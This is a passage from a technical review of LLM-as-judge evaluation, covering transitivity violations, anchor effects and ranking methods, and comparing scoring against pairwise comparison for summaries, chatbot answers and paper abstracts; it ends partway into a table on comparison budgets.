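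Changing the prompt did not reduce the number of violations. Adding a checklist of questions about each instruction left it at 23. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but raised the number of violations to 47, and also letting it declare ties raised the number to 92.

### Whole systems and the choice of anchor

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, leaving none among the 1,140 possible triples of twenty models. This result depended on averaging the verdicts from both orders in which the two responses were shown. When they instead used one randomly chosen verdict per pair and instruction, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

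The averaged win rates satisfied weak stochastic transitivity but not the strong version, because the ranking changed with the anchor. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% kept the same rank from one ranking to another.

Exact rank is a strict measure, because when two adjacent models swap places, both count as changed. Two of the models in the table above are less than one point apart on AlpacaEval, and chance alone could swap them. Xu and colleagues don't report how much the rankings would change with the same anchor and new instructions, so it is unclear how much of the instability is due to the anchor.

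In one reported example of mismatched win rates, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry condition, GPT-4-Turbo should then win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. If the 50% is exact, the result also breaks strong stochastic transitivity, which requires two evenly matched models to do equally well against any third.

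The mismatch may be due to chance. If each win rate came from 805 independent wins and losses, the 4-point gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 5.4 points. The true margin is probably narrower, because the judge gave graded preferences and the three comparisons used the same instructions and answers, so the mismatch could be real. But with 1,140 triples to choose from, it would be easy to find one that missed by 4 points by chance. Xu and colleagues' measure of mismatch averages 0.0004 over all the triples, which corresponds to 2 or 3 percentage points at win rates near 70%, and sampling error could account for most of that.

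Averaging can also create a mismatch even when the judge is consistent. Suppose the Bradley–Terry condition holds on every article. On half of them, A beats B and B beats C, each 90% of the time, and on the other half all three systems are equal. The overall win rates are then 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 74% for A over C. Applying Bradley–Terry to the first two rates would give 84% for the third.

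Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin, in which every system meets every other, with a Bradley–Terry fit to the results. They checked it against Chatbot Arena's human ranking of the same models, with and without a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Their Kendall correlations convert into the number of pairs, out of 190, that each method put in the wrong order:

| | One anchor | Round robin |
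|---|---|---|
| No length correction: Spearman | 0.814 | 0.854 |
| No length correction: pairs in the wrong order | 35 | 30 |
| Length correction: Spearman | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| Length correction: pairs in the wrong order | 17 | 13 |

The round robin corrected four or five pairs, possibly just because it used ten times as many comparisons. Correcting for length fixed 17 or 18 pairs, though part of that larger gain arose because the chosen Arena ranking also adjusts for style. Even so, length bias, which produces no cycles, seems to have distorted the ranking more than any lack of transitivity did.

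### Cycles between summaries

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted cycles on SummEval, the collection of news summaries with expert ratings. They used 30 articles and eight of the sixteen systems, which gives 56 triples per article. Four models compared every pair three times on each of the four criteria. These are the results for coherence:

| Judge | Triples that form a cycle | Articles with at least one cycle | Most cycles on one article |
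|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 17 |

On the other criteria, between 37% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the low overall rates hide widespread inconsistency and that evaluators should also report the share of affected articles.

The share of articles with at least one cycle is high mainly because each article has so many triples. If 0.8% of triples are cyclic, an article has 0.45 cycles on average, and 36% of articles would have at least one if the cycles fell at random. Llama's figure was 33%. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts a rate of 2% for three evenly spaced summaries when the better of two neighbours wins 90% of the time, so most of these cycles need no special explanation.

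Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated, affecting 50% of articles when a random spread would have affected about 90%. One odd verdict can cause several cycles. For example, if the worst of eight summaries beats the best, those two form a cycle with each of the six in between.

To judge how bad 17 cycles on one article is, it helps to know the maximum. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend a measure that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940, the coefficient of consistency:

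ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of cycles. The largest possible number, T_max, is n(n² − 4)/24 when the number of items n is even and n(n² − 1)/24 when it is odd. An evaluator can calculate T without checking each triple, from the number of rivals s that each item beat:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum, over all items, of s(s − 1)/2

For eight summaries T_max is 20, so 17 cycles give a ζ of 0.15. Coin flips would produce 14 cycles on average and a ζ of 0.30. Mistral Small's verdicts on that article were no more consistent than guesses, so an evaluator could reasonably have a person judge the summaries of such an article.

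Gupta and Kumar's cycle rates vary more between judges than between criteria, which doesn't support their conclusion that the criterion affects reliability more than the choice of judge does. Averaged over the criteria, the rates range from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral Small. Averaged over the judges, they range from 2.1% for relevance to 2.9% for fluency. With three repetitions per pair, the study also can't have shown each pair equally often in both orders, so position bias may have added or removed cycles.

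### Why some studies report much higher rates

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates exclude triples in which the first two verdicts already ruled out a cycle, for instance because B had beaten both A and C. This exclusion raises the rates. A judge choosing at random would violate transitivity in 33% of the remaining triples, or 50% if the study also excluded triples in which B lost both times.

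The violation rates are a poor guide to which judge was best. GPT-4o had less than a third of Gemini's violations, but the two agreed with human preferences almost equally often, on 69.4% and 68.3% of pairs. A simple statistical model also reached 68.3%, and it can't produce cycles because it ranks answers by a weighted sum of nine qualities, such as coherence and completeness.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) included ties when they tested for transitivity. They showed the judge model each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. They then counted a set of four or five answers as inconsistent if it contained any violation of transitivity. GPT-4o's verdicts were inconsistent on 11.7% of the sets of four and 24.3% of the sets of five. A set of five contains ten triples, so many sets can be inconsistent even when the violation rate per triple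 is modest.

Most of the transitivity violations that Wang and colleagues found involved ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) puts the share at 85–90%. In a typical case, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A sensible judge could reach all three verdicts, because two differences in quality that are too small for it to detect may add up to one that it can.

Wang and colleagues reduced the number of ties by adding the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, loss or tie) across the two orders and taking the most probable one. GPT-4o's rate for sets of five fell from 24.3% to 6.0%. Its agreement with human-checked verdicts rose much less, from 78.7% to 81.5%.

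*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval. This is the share of answers that belong to any loop of wins and ties. If a judge ranks five answers in a consistent order but calls the first and last a tie, that one tie puts all five in a loop, and all five count as non-transitive.

Yu and colleagues also removed contradictory verdicts from the training data for a smaller judge. The share of answers in loops fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, while agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Like the results for *TrustJudge*, this suggests a judge can become much more transitive without becoming much more accurate.

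### Whether the inconsistency affects the ranking

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistent verdicts mostly concern pairs of similar quality, and that these pairs have little influence on the overall order. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood by the gap between the two items' log-strengths. The gap is 0.41 for a pair in which the better text wins 60% of the time, and 2.94 for one in which it wins 95% of the time. A win for the worse text in the second pair is therefore about seven times as strong a sign of a problem with the judge.

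The first simulation used judges that each agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs but made their errors on different pairs. The rankings were much less accurate when the errors fell on pairs whose items were far apart.

They then tested six small models on two collections with human ratings: 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays. A pair counted as a tie if the judge changed its verdict when the order changed. In all twelve tests, the share of triples that formed a true cycle was 0.0%. Nearly all the violations were of the kind in which two pairs tie and the third doesn't. These are the results for four of the judges on the reading passages:

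| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Same verdict, closest quarter | Same verdict, furthest quarter | Violations, ties counted | Spearman's correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 27.2% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 10.7% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 9.9% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 7.8% | 0.83 |

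Gemma 3 4B gave a different verdict on 78% of pairs when the two texts switched order, yet its ranking was almost as close to the teachers' as GPT-5.4 nano's was. Across the twelve tests, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90, compared with only 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs.

The case against using transitivity to choose a judge is weaker. More violations went with lower accuracy, as one would expect, and the correlation was fairly strong at −0.61. It was not statistically significant, but with twelve results from six models, a real relationship of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

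The collections also favour the argument, because their passages and essays vary widely in quality. Someone choosing between three good summarisers has only close pairs to compare and needs to order them correctly. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more in such cases. A consistent preference for longer texts would also put the same closely ranked texts in the wrong order every time.

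Pokharel and colleagues challenge the premise that inconsistency depends on how close two items are. They had three small models compare households waiting for housing and patients in an emergency department. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths, the share of triples that form cycles falls quickly as the number of items grows, because most triples then contain items that are far apart. The share stayed flat in their data, and they conclude that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley–Terry pattern.

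This conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. The smaller sets were random samples from the larger ones, and a random sample has, on average, the same share of cycles as the full set, whatever produced the verdicts. Equal spacing is also the wrong comparison, because adding households from the same city barely extends the range of need, so a Bradley–Terry judge would also show a flat rate of cycles.

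Their other main finding is better supported. Qwen2.5 7B produced the most stable rankings across runs on all four datasets, but it was the least transitive of the three models on three of those datasets. So a low ζ does not prove that a ranking will change if someone repeats the comparisons.

### Ranking methods that allow cycles

Some ranking methods, such as the Schulze method from voting theory, don't assume that each system has a single strength. The Schulze method compares two systems by the strongest chain of wins from each to the other, where a chain is as strong as its weakest win. In an invented example with 100 comparisons per pair, A beats B 70–30, B beats C 65–35 and C beats A 55–45. A's strongest chain to C goes through B and has a strength of 65, while C's strongest chain to A is its direct win, at 55. The method therefore ranks A above C despite the direct result, and the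 full order is A, B, C.

Another method, called minimum feedback arc set, looks for the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. If each verdict is drawn as an arrow, the contradicted verdicts are the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. In the example, the order A, B, C contradicts 120 of the 300 verdicts and the next best order contradicts 140. Bradley–Terry gives the same order, because A has 115 wins, B has 95 and C has 90.

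The methods can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 60–40, while B beats C 75–25. In a round robin with equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks systems by their total wins, so A comes first with 120 to B's 115. Now the company behind C enters a near-copy, D, which gets the same results as C against A and B and splits its comparisons with C evenly. B's total rises to 190 and A's to 180, so Bradley–Terry puts B first, although A still beats B 60% of the time. The other two methods keep A first because it beats every other system. This is a good reason to consider them for a leaderboard where one company can enter many versions of the same model.

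The Schulze method and the minimum feedback arc set are also more suitable than Bradley–Terry when a cycle is real, as in the example with three criteria. Bradley–Terry would rate the three systems equal, which a reader could take to mean that judges find them equally good. The Schulze method also gives a three-way tie if all the wins are the same size, but the evaluator sees the win rates that caused it. However, both methods produce only an order and don't show how far apart the systems are, and finding an exact minimum feedback arc set is slow when there are many systems.

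Gupta and Kumar tested whether these methods bring rankings closer to human ones. They ranked the eight SummEval systems for coherence in five ways: by win rate, by Bradley–Terry, by the Schulze method, by an exact minimum feedback arc set, and by Copeland's method, a quick approximation that counts how many rivals each system beats. Converted from Kendall's correlations, these are the numbers of pairs, out of 28, that each method put in a different order from the human experts:

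| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Small 3.1 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 6 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Bradley–Terry | 6 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Copeland | 6 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Schulze | 5 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Minimum feedback arc set | 5 | 5 | 13 | 5 |

Allowing for cycles corrected the order of one pair when Llama was the judge, made one correct pair wrong when GPT-4o mini was, and changed nothing for the other two judges. The data contained so few cycles that the methods had little to correct. The choice of judge mattered far more, and with Mistral Small's verdicts, every method produced an order only slightly better than random.

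## Which method ranks summarisation systems more as people do

Tied scores, flipped verdicts and cycles are indirect evidence about which method to use. Researchers can compare the methods more directly by having the same judges score summaries individually and also judge them in pairs. If the judges are language models, researchers check which method's results are closer to human ratings. If the judges are people, there is no better authority to check against, so researchers test whether a second group of people would rank the systems the same way.

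### People scoring and people ranking

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found 95 human evaluations in papers on new summarisers from 2017 to 2019. Of these, 43 used a rating scale and 32 used ranking or comparison. To see which method was more reliable, they tried both on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with four model-written summaries and one gold reference. Some participants scored each summary from 1 to 7, while others ranked all five without ties. The researchers ran each method once for coherence and once for repetition, and three people judged every summary.

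They then randomly split the judgments into two groups that shared no people or articles, and calculated each system's average score in both. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The split-half reliability is the average correlation between the two sets of scores. They also measured agreement on individual summaries, using an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Coherence, scoring | Coherence, ranking | Repetition, scoring | Repetition, ranking |
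|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability of system averages | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Agreement on individual summaries | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Ranking was more reliable for coherence and scoring was more reliable for repetition. Steen and Markert suggest that scoring did better on repetition because most of the summaries had none. Participants who scored the summaries could give them all a 7, but those who ranked them had to invent an order, which some complained was difficult.

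Ranking and scoring put the systems in almost the same order. On repetition, the order of the five systems was identical. On coherence, the methods disagreed only about the order of the gold references and one model, which neither method could reliably separate. Ranking took less of the participants' time to give a stable result for coherence, but it needed extra effort to become as reliable as scoring for repetition.

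Steen and Markert also found that the usual significance tests can be unreliable for both methods. These tests treat every judgment as independent, although one person judges many summaries and may consistently like one system's style. In simulations with equally good systems, the tests gave a significant result up to eight times as often as they should have.

### Why the gap depends on how far apart the systems are

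*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) found a much larger difference between the methods. Crowd workers read an article and four summaries of it, each by a different model. For scoring, they rated each summary's factual consistency with the article from 1 to 5. For best-worst scaling, they picked the most and least consistent summaries. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two.

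The researchers used 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, a collection of online articles with one-sentence summaries. They also tried a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers rated the size of the difference between their two choices. These are the split-half reliabilities:

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
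| Best and worst | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Scores from 1 to 10 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst, with size of difference | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The contrast between the datasets has a simple statistical explanation. Split-half reliability is roughly

V / (V + E)

where V is the variance between the systems' true averages and E is the variance that chance adds to each half. Reliability therefore falls when the systems are closer together, even if people judge just as carefully. On XSum, the systems' average scores ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, but on CNN/DailyMail only from 3.86 to 4.02. The variance between systems was about 15 times smaller on CNN/DailyMail. With the same amount of chance error as on XSum, that alone would reduce a reliability of 0.93 to about 0.46, the value Tang and colleagues measured. The exact match is partly luck, since some of the small spread on CNN/DailyMail is itself due to chance.

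Individual scores were noisy. When 43 workers repeated their ratings a week later, their scores changed by an average of 0.92 points, almost six times the gap between the best and worst systems on CNN/DailyMail.

The high reliability on XSum is also weaker evidence of agreement between workers than it seems. One old model, BERTSUM, scored half a point below the next worst and accounts for 72% of the variance between the four averages. Two groups of workers could produce a high correlation by agreeing that BERTSUM was worst, even if they disagreed on the order of the other three.

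Best-worst scaling did well on CNN/DailyMail even though the systems were close in quality. Differences in how strictly workers rated can't explain its advantage, because each worker judged all four systems equally often, so a lenient worker would raise all four averages. Tang and colleagues attribute the advantage to workers having to look for a difference between two summaries that they would otherwise both have given a 5.

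Forced choices made the repetition rankings less reliable, so they don't always help distinguish systems of similar quality. They help when the scale is too coarse to show a small difference between summaries. Two summaries that both deserve a 4 for accuracy may still contain different mistakes, but if neither summary repeats itself, there is no difference in repetition to judge. An evaluator can look for such differences in a small pilot by checking whether people who give two summaries the same score can explain why one is better.

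Even a reliable method can rank systems in the wrong order if workers share a bias, such as a preference for summaries that copy the article's wording.

### Small language models as judges

*LLM Comparative Assessment* ran one of the first direct tests with language models, in 2023. The judges were freely downloadable models, including Google's FlanT5 and Meta's Llama 2, and they judged the SummEval summaries in three ways:

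- Plain scoring: the model gave a score from 1 to 10 in response to a short prompt.
- Weighted scoring: the model used G-Eval's detailed instructions, and the researchers averaged the possible scores by their probabilities.
- Comparison: the model judged every pair of summaries in both orders, and the researchers ranked the summaries by win rate.

The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings.

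| Judge and method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 3B, plain scoring | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| FlanT5 3B, weighted scoring | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| FlanT5 3B, comparison | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain scoring | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, weighted scoring | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
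| Llama 2 7B, comparison | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, plain scoring | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B, weighted scoring | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Llama 2 13B, comparison | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Pairwise comparison matched human rankings much more closely than plain scoring did, but the two methods were not tested on equal terms. Each plain score was one randomly sampled answer from the model, while each summary's win rate came from 30 comparisons that used the model's probabilities directly. Comparison also took 240 model calls per article, against 16 for scoring.

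Weighted scoring is a fairer baseline. Against it, the advantage of pairwise comparison disappears for Llama 2 7B and shrinks to 0.04 for Llama 2 13B, which was better at scoring coherence than at comparing it. FlanT5 still did far better with comparison, and its 3-billion-parameter version roughly matched another group's published results for scoring by ChatGPT, a much larger model.

Scoring matched human ratings better than comparison on at least one kind of text, sentences generated from structured data. When FlanT5 3B judged whether each sentence had the same meaning as the data, its correlation with human ratings was 0.39 when it scored the sentences and 0.13 when it compared them.

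### Stronger judges

In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first tested whether they could correct a model's scores without using comparisons. They adjusted the scores so that high and low ones were as common as in human ratings. On SummEval, this raised the average error from 0.78 to 0.86 points. They concluded that the model applied different standards for each score than people did, and was not merely too generous or too strict.

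Their alternative, PairS, builds short sorted lists of summaries and merges them by repeatedly comparing the summaries at the front of each list. When a comparison is uncertain, it keeps more than one possible order. They tested it on SummEval and on Newsroom, another collection of news summaries. The table shows the correlations for each collection, averaged over four criteria.

| Judge | SummEval, weighted scoring | SummEval, comparison | Newsroom, weighted scoring | Newsroom, comparison |
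|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The two small models gained a lot from comparison on Newsroom, and the two GPT models gained 0.05 to 0.07 on both collections. Lawrence and colleagues' later test with Llama 3 8B fits this pattern: PairS was 0.04 ahead of weighted scoring on SummEval.

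The exception was consistency on SummEval, where people had given 86.7% of the summaries a 5. Comparison lowered Mistral's correlation from 0.39 to 0.30 and GPT-3.5's from 0.47 to 0.45. GPT-4 Turbo's rose by 0.02, compared with 0.08 on coherence. Forcing a judge to choose between two faultless summaries only adds noise, as with repetition in the human study. SummEval is therefore also a poor test of whether comparison helps with factual accuracy.

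Experimental setup can matter as much as the method. With weighted scoring on SummEval, Llama 2 7B had an average correlation of 0.27 in *LLM Comparative Assessment* and 0.16 in Liu and colleagues' study. That difference of 0.11 is about twice what GPT-4 Turbo gained from comparison.

### From individual summaries to whole systems

Nearly all of these results measure summary-level agreement. Someone choosing a summariser needs system-level agreement, and a method that is better at one isn't always better at the other.

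*LLM Comparative Assessment* reports results at both levels for one collection of 179 podcasts, each with 15 summaries that people had rated for overall quality. It uses plain scoring here because the researchers had no G-Eval instructions for podcasts.

| Judge | Systems, scoring | Systems, comparison | Summaries, scoring | Summaries, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
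| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Llama 2 7B's scores were almost useless for ranking the summaries of a single podcast, but when averaged over 179 podcasts, they ranked the systems as well as the model's comparisons did, because the errors mostly cancelled out. For the 13B model, comparison was clearly better at ranking both the summaries of a single podcast and the systems, and the gap of 0.17 over 15 systems is probably not due to chance. However, neither model can have processed a typical transcript in full, because the transcripts averaged more than 5,000 tokens and Llama 2 can take in only about 4,000.

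Other system-level evidence on summaries is limited. The evidence for CREAM's improvement comes from only three systems. In the 2026 study of human and model summaries, Liu and colleagues had each model judge score and rank six summaries in a single prompt, so the scores were not independent of the comparison. The larger tests of system rankings use general chatbot answers, and their results may not carry over to summaries because the judge must check a summary against a long source.

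### Ranking chatbots by scores and by comparisons

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 chatbots with 12 judges and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. They used the AlpacaEval instructions and Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that people had sent to chatbots.

They also separated how the judge gives its verdict from how the evaluator combines the verdicts, two things that other studies mix together. They combined separate scores in two ways, by averaging them and by turning them into wins and losses for a Bradley–Terry fit. The table converts their Kendall correlations into the number of chatbot pairs, out of 153, that each method put in the wrong order.

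| Judge and prompts | Average score | Scores turned into wins | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena Hard | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Arena Hard | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arena Hard | 40 | 33 | 14 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Arena Hard | 37 | 61 | 31 |
| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval | 23 | 21 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | 24 | 23 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, AlpacaEval | 46 | 21 | 18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, AlpacaEval | 66 | 51 | 47 |

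For the two GPT-4 judges, average scores did slightly better on Arena Hard and comparison did better on AlpacaEval. For Llama and Mixtral, comparison did better on both sets, by a large margin for Llama.

On AlpacaEval, most of Llama's disadvantage came from averaging. Turning the same scores into wins cut the number of wrong pairs from 46 to 21, only three more than direct comparison. Gao and colleagues found that the smaller judges gave nearly every answer a similar score, so an average hid slight preferences that a count of wins preserved. But for Mixtral, another of the smaller judges, turning scores into wins on Arena Hard raised the number of wrong pairs from 37 to 61.

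Comparing every pair of 18 systems in both orders takes 17 times as many calls as scoring each answer once. With an equal number of calls, scoring was slightly better for strong judges, but comparison was still much better for some of the weaker ones.

The wording of the comparison also mattered. Some evaluators let the judge say that an answer is much better, slightly better or equal, instead of only naming a winner. Language models mostly did worse with this five-step question, although crowd workers had become more reliable when they rated the size of a difference. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.66, and Llama's from 0.90 to 0.50.

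### Closely matched systems

Gao and colleagues then recalculated the correlations using only pairs of chatbots with similar human ratings. They left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so people could tell the chatbots in each remaining pair apart. The correlations fell sharply for almost every combination of judge and method. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, Kendall's correlation dropped by about 0.25 when the chatbots in each pair were within about 40 rating points of each other.

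A drop of 0.25 means that about 12 more pairs in every 100 are in the wrong order. A 40-point Elo gap corresponds to a 56% win rate, a realistic difference between two versions of one product. Deutsch and colleagues had found the same weakness in ROUGE. Replacing word overlap with a language model has raised the overall correlations, but the problem remains whether the model scores summaries or compares them.

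### A larger test that favoured scoring

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, used the same Arena Hard prompts with 63 chatbots, 59 of which had human ratings. Ten language models judged the answers in four ways. These are the average Kendall correlations with the human ranking:

| How the judge gives its verdict | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A score from 0 to 100 | 0.75 |
| One of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good" | 0.74 |
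| Comparison with an answer by an early version of GPT-4 | 0.71 |
| Probability of answering yes to "Is this a good response?" | 0.68 |

The two scoring methods were significantly better than comparison, except with GPT-4o, which did best with comparison. A score of 0.71 instead of 0.75 means two more pairs in every 100 are in the wrong order.

*JuStRank* shows that scoring can beat comparison with a single anchor, but not that it beats a full round robin. Gera and colleagues compared every chatbot with the same anchor, and their judges answered on a five-step scale. Gao and colleagues tested that anchor on the same prompts. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, a full round robin with a plain choice put 14 of 153 pairs in the wrong order. Using the anchor raised this to 18, and adding the five-step scale raised it to 25.

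The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method, and the two interacted strongly, so the best method for one model was often not the best for another. The five judges that Han and Kim tested differed even more, but they made only pairwise comparisons, so the results can't show whether the weakest would have done better by assigning scores. A majority vote of all five had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the human ranking, lower than either of the best two judges achieved alone.

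Gera and colleagues also tested eight reward models, which are trained to give an answer a numerical score, usually from examples of which answer people preferred. One with only 8 billion parameters reached a correlation of 0.82, compared with the study's highest of 0.83. A model trained this way learns from comparisons but scores each output separately, so it can have some of the benefits of both methods.

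The judges also differed in two other ways. Some exaggerated the gaps between systems. When people preferred one chatbot to another 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time, which would stretch a 241-point Elo lead to over 382 points. This happened more when judges scored answers than when they compared them. Exaggerating the gaps does little harm to a ranking and can reduce the number of outputs an evaluator needs, but it makes the ratings misleading as predictions of what people will prefer.

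Judges also differed in how unevenly they treated particular systems. Most overrated the model Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They underrated one version of GPT-4, which people ranked 27th and the judges ranked 38th on average. The most uneven judges produced less accurate rankings. A judge's accuracy on individual answers may not reveal this problem, because errors that all favour one system don't average out.

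### Scoring and comparing research papers

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* tested both methods on another kind of text. GPT-4o mini judged 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and the researchers compared its results with the average scores from human reviewers. The judge saw only titles and abstracts. The study tested five methods, including these three:

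- Direct scoring: it rated each paper from 1 to 10 in one call.
- Elo: it made 1,160 comparisons, 10 per paper on average, with K set at 32.
- A Swiss tournament: over eight rounds, it compared papers that had similar records so far.

Spearman's correlation with the reviewers' scores was 0.42 for direct scoring, 0.41 for Elo and 0.08 for the Swiss tournament. The difference between direct scoring and Elo is too small to be meaningful (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.15). The Swiss tournament used only a fifth fewer comparisons than Elo, which is unlikely to explain its poor result. Pairing papers with similar records may have left the judge with mostly close comparisons, which it could not decide reliably.

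Direct scoring was also much cheaper. Averaging five scores per paper, which used the same budget as Elo, raised its correlation to 0.48. Elo might have done better with a Bradley–Terry fit, because its ratings depended on the order in which the verdicts came back.

The direct scores exceeded the reviewers' by 2.1 points on average, and 97% of them were between 6 and 8. With 6 as the threshold for acceptance, direct scoring rejected only 4% of the papers that reviewers had placed below it, while Elo rejected 66%. This difference is weaker evidence for comparison than it seems, because the researchers had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the range from 1 to 10, which pushed many papers below 6.

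To test how well each method ordered the papers, regardless of where its threshold had been set, they reset each threshold so that the method rejected the correct share of papers. On all 11,513 scored submissions, Cohen's kappa with the reviewers' decisions was then 0.11 for direct scoring and 0.08 for Elo. Both figures are close to chance, and rejecting every paper would have matched the reviewers' decisions more often than either method did. An evaluator using a minimum score for summaries should likewise set it from human-rated examples rather than rely on the scale's description of a 6.

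The results also changed with the judge and the standard. With Llama 3.3 70B, no method had a correlation above 0.14. On the 126 papers with usable citation data, Elo ratings agreed with citation counts better than direct scores did (0.31 versus 0.24). Elo ratings also agreed better with reviewers on those papers, but the two methods had been nearly tied on all 232, so which one does better depends on the papers sampled.

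### The results side by side

The last column gives correlations. In the human studies, they measure how well two groups of people agree about the systems, and in the others, how well a model judge agrees with people.

| Study and text | Judge | Level | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steen and Markert, coherence of news summaries | Crowd workers | Systems | Ranking by 0.02 (0.98 to 0.96) |
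| Steen and Markert, repetition in news summaries | Crowd workers | Systems | Scoring by 0.04 (0.95 to 0.91) |
| Tang and colleagues, factual consistency, CNN/DailyMail | Crowd workers | Systems | Best-worst by 0.42 (0.88 to 0.46) |
| Tang and colleagues, factual consistency, XSum | Crowd workers | Systems | Scoring by 0.02 (0.93 to 0.90, before rounding) |
| *LLM Comparative Assessment*, SummEval | Llama 2 13B | Summaries | Comparison by 0.04 (0.39 to 0.35) |
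| *LLM Comparative Assessment*, podcast summaries | Llama 2 13B | Systems | Comparison by 0.17 (0.97 to 0.80) |
| *LLM Comparative Assessment*, podcast summaries | Llama 2 7B | Systems | No real difference (0.88 and 0.89) |
| Liu and colleagues (2024), SummEval | GPT-4 Turbo | Summaries | Comparison by 0.05 (0.52 to 0.47) |
| Gao and colleagues (2025), chatbot answers, Arena Hard | GPT-4o | Systems | Scoring by 0.02 (0.96 to 0.94) |
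| Gao and colleagues (2025), chatbot answers, Arena Hard | Llama 3.1 70B | Systems | Comparison by 0.25 (0.93 to 0.69) |
| Gera and colleagues, chatbot answers | Ten models, averaged | Systems | Scoring by 0.04 (0.75 to 0.71) |
| *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, abstracts | GPT-4o mini, equal calls | Individual papers | Scoring by 0.07 (0.48 to 0.41) |

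## How many comparisons are needed, and against which opponents

In some of those tests, comparison lost its advantage once scoring had the same number of calls. Suppose an evaluator wants to rank 16 summarisers on 100 articles with one model as the judge:

| Method | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Score each summary once | 16 × 100 | 1,600 |
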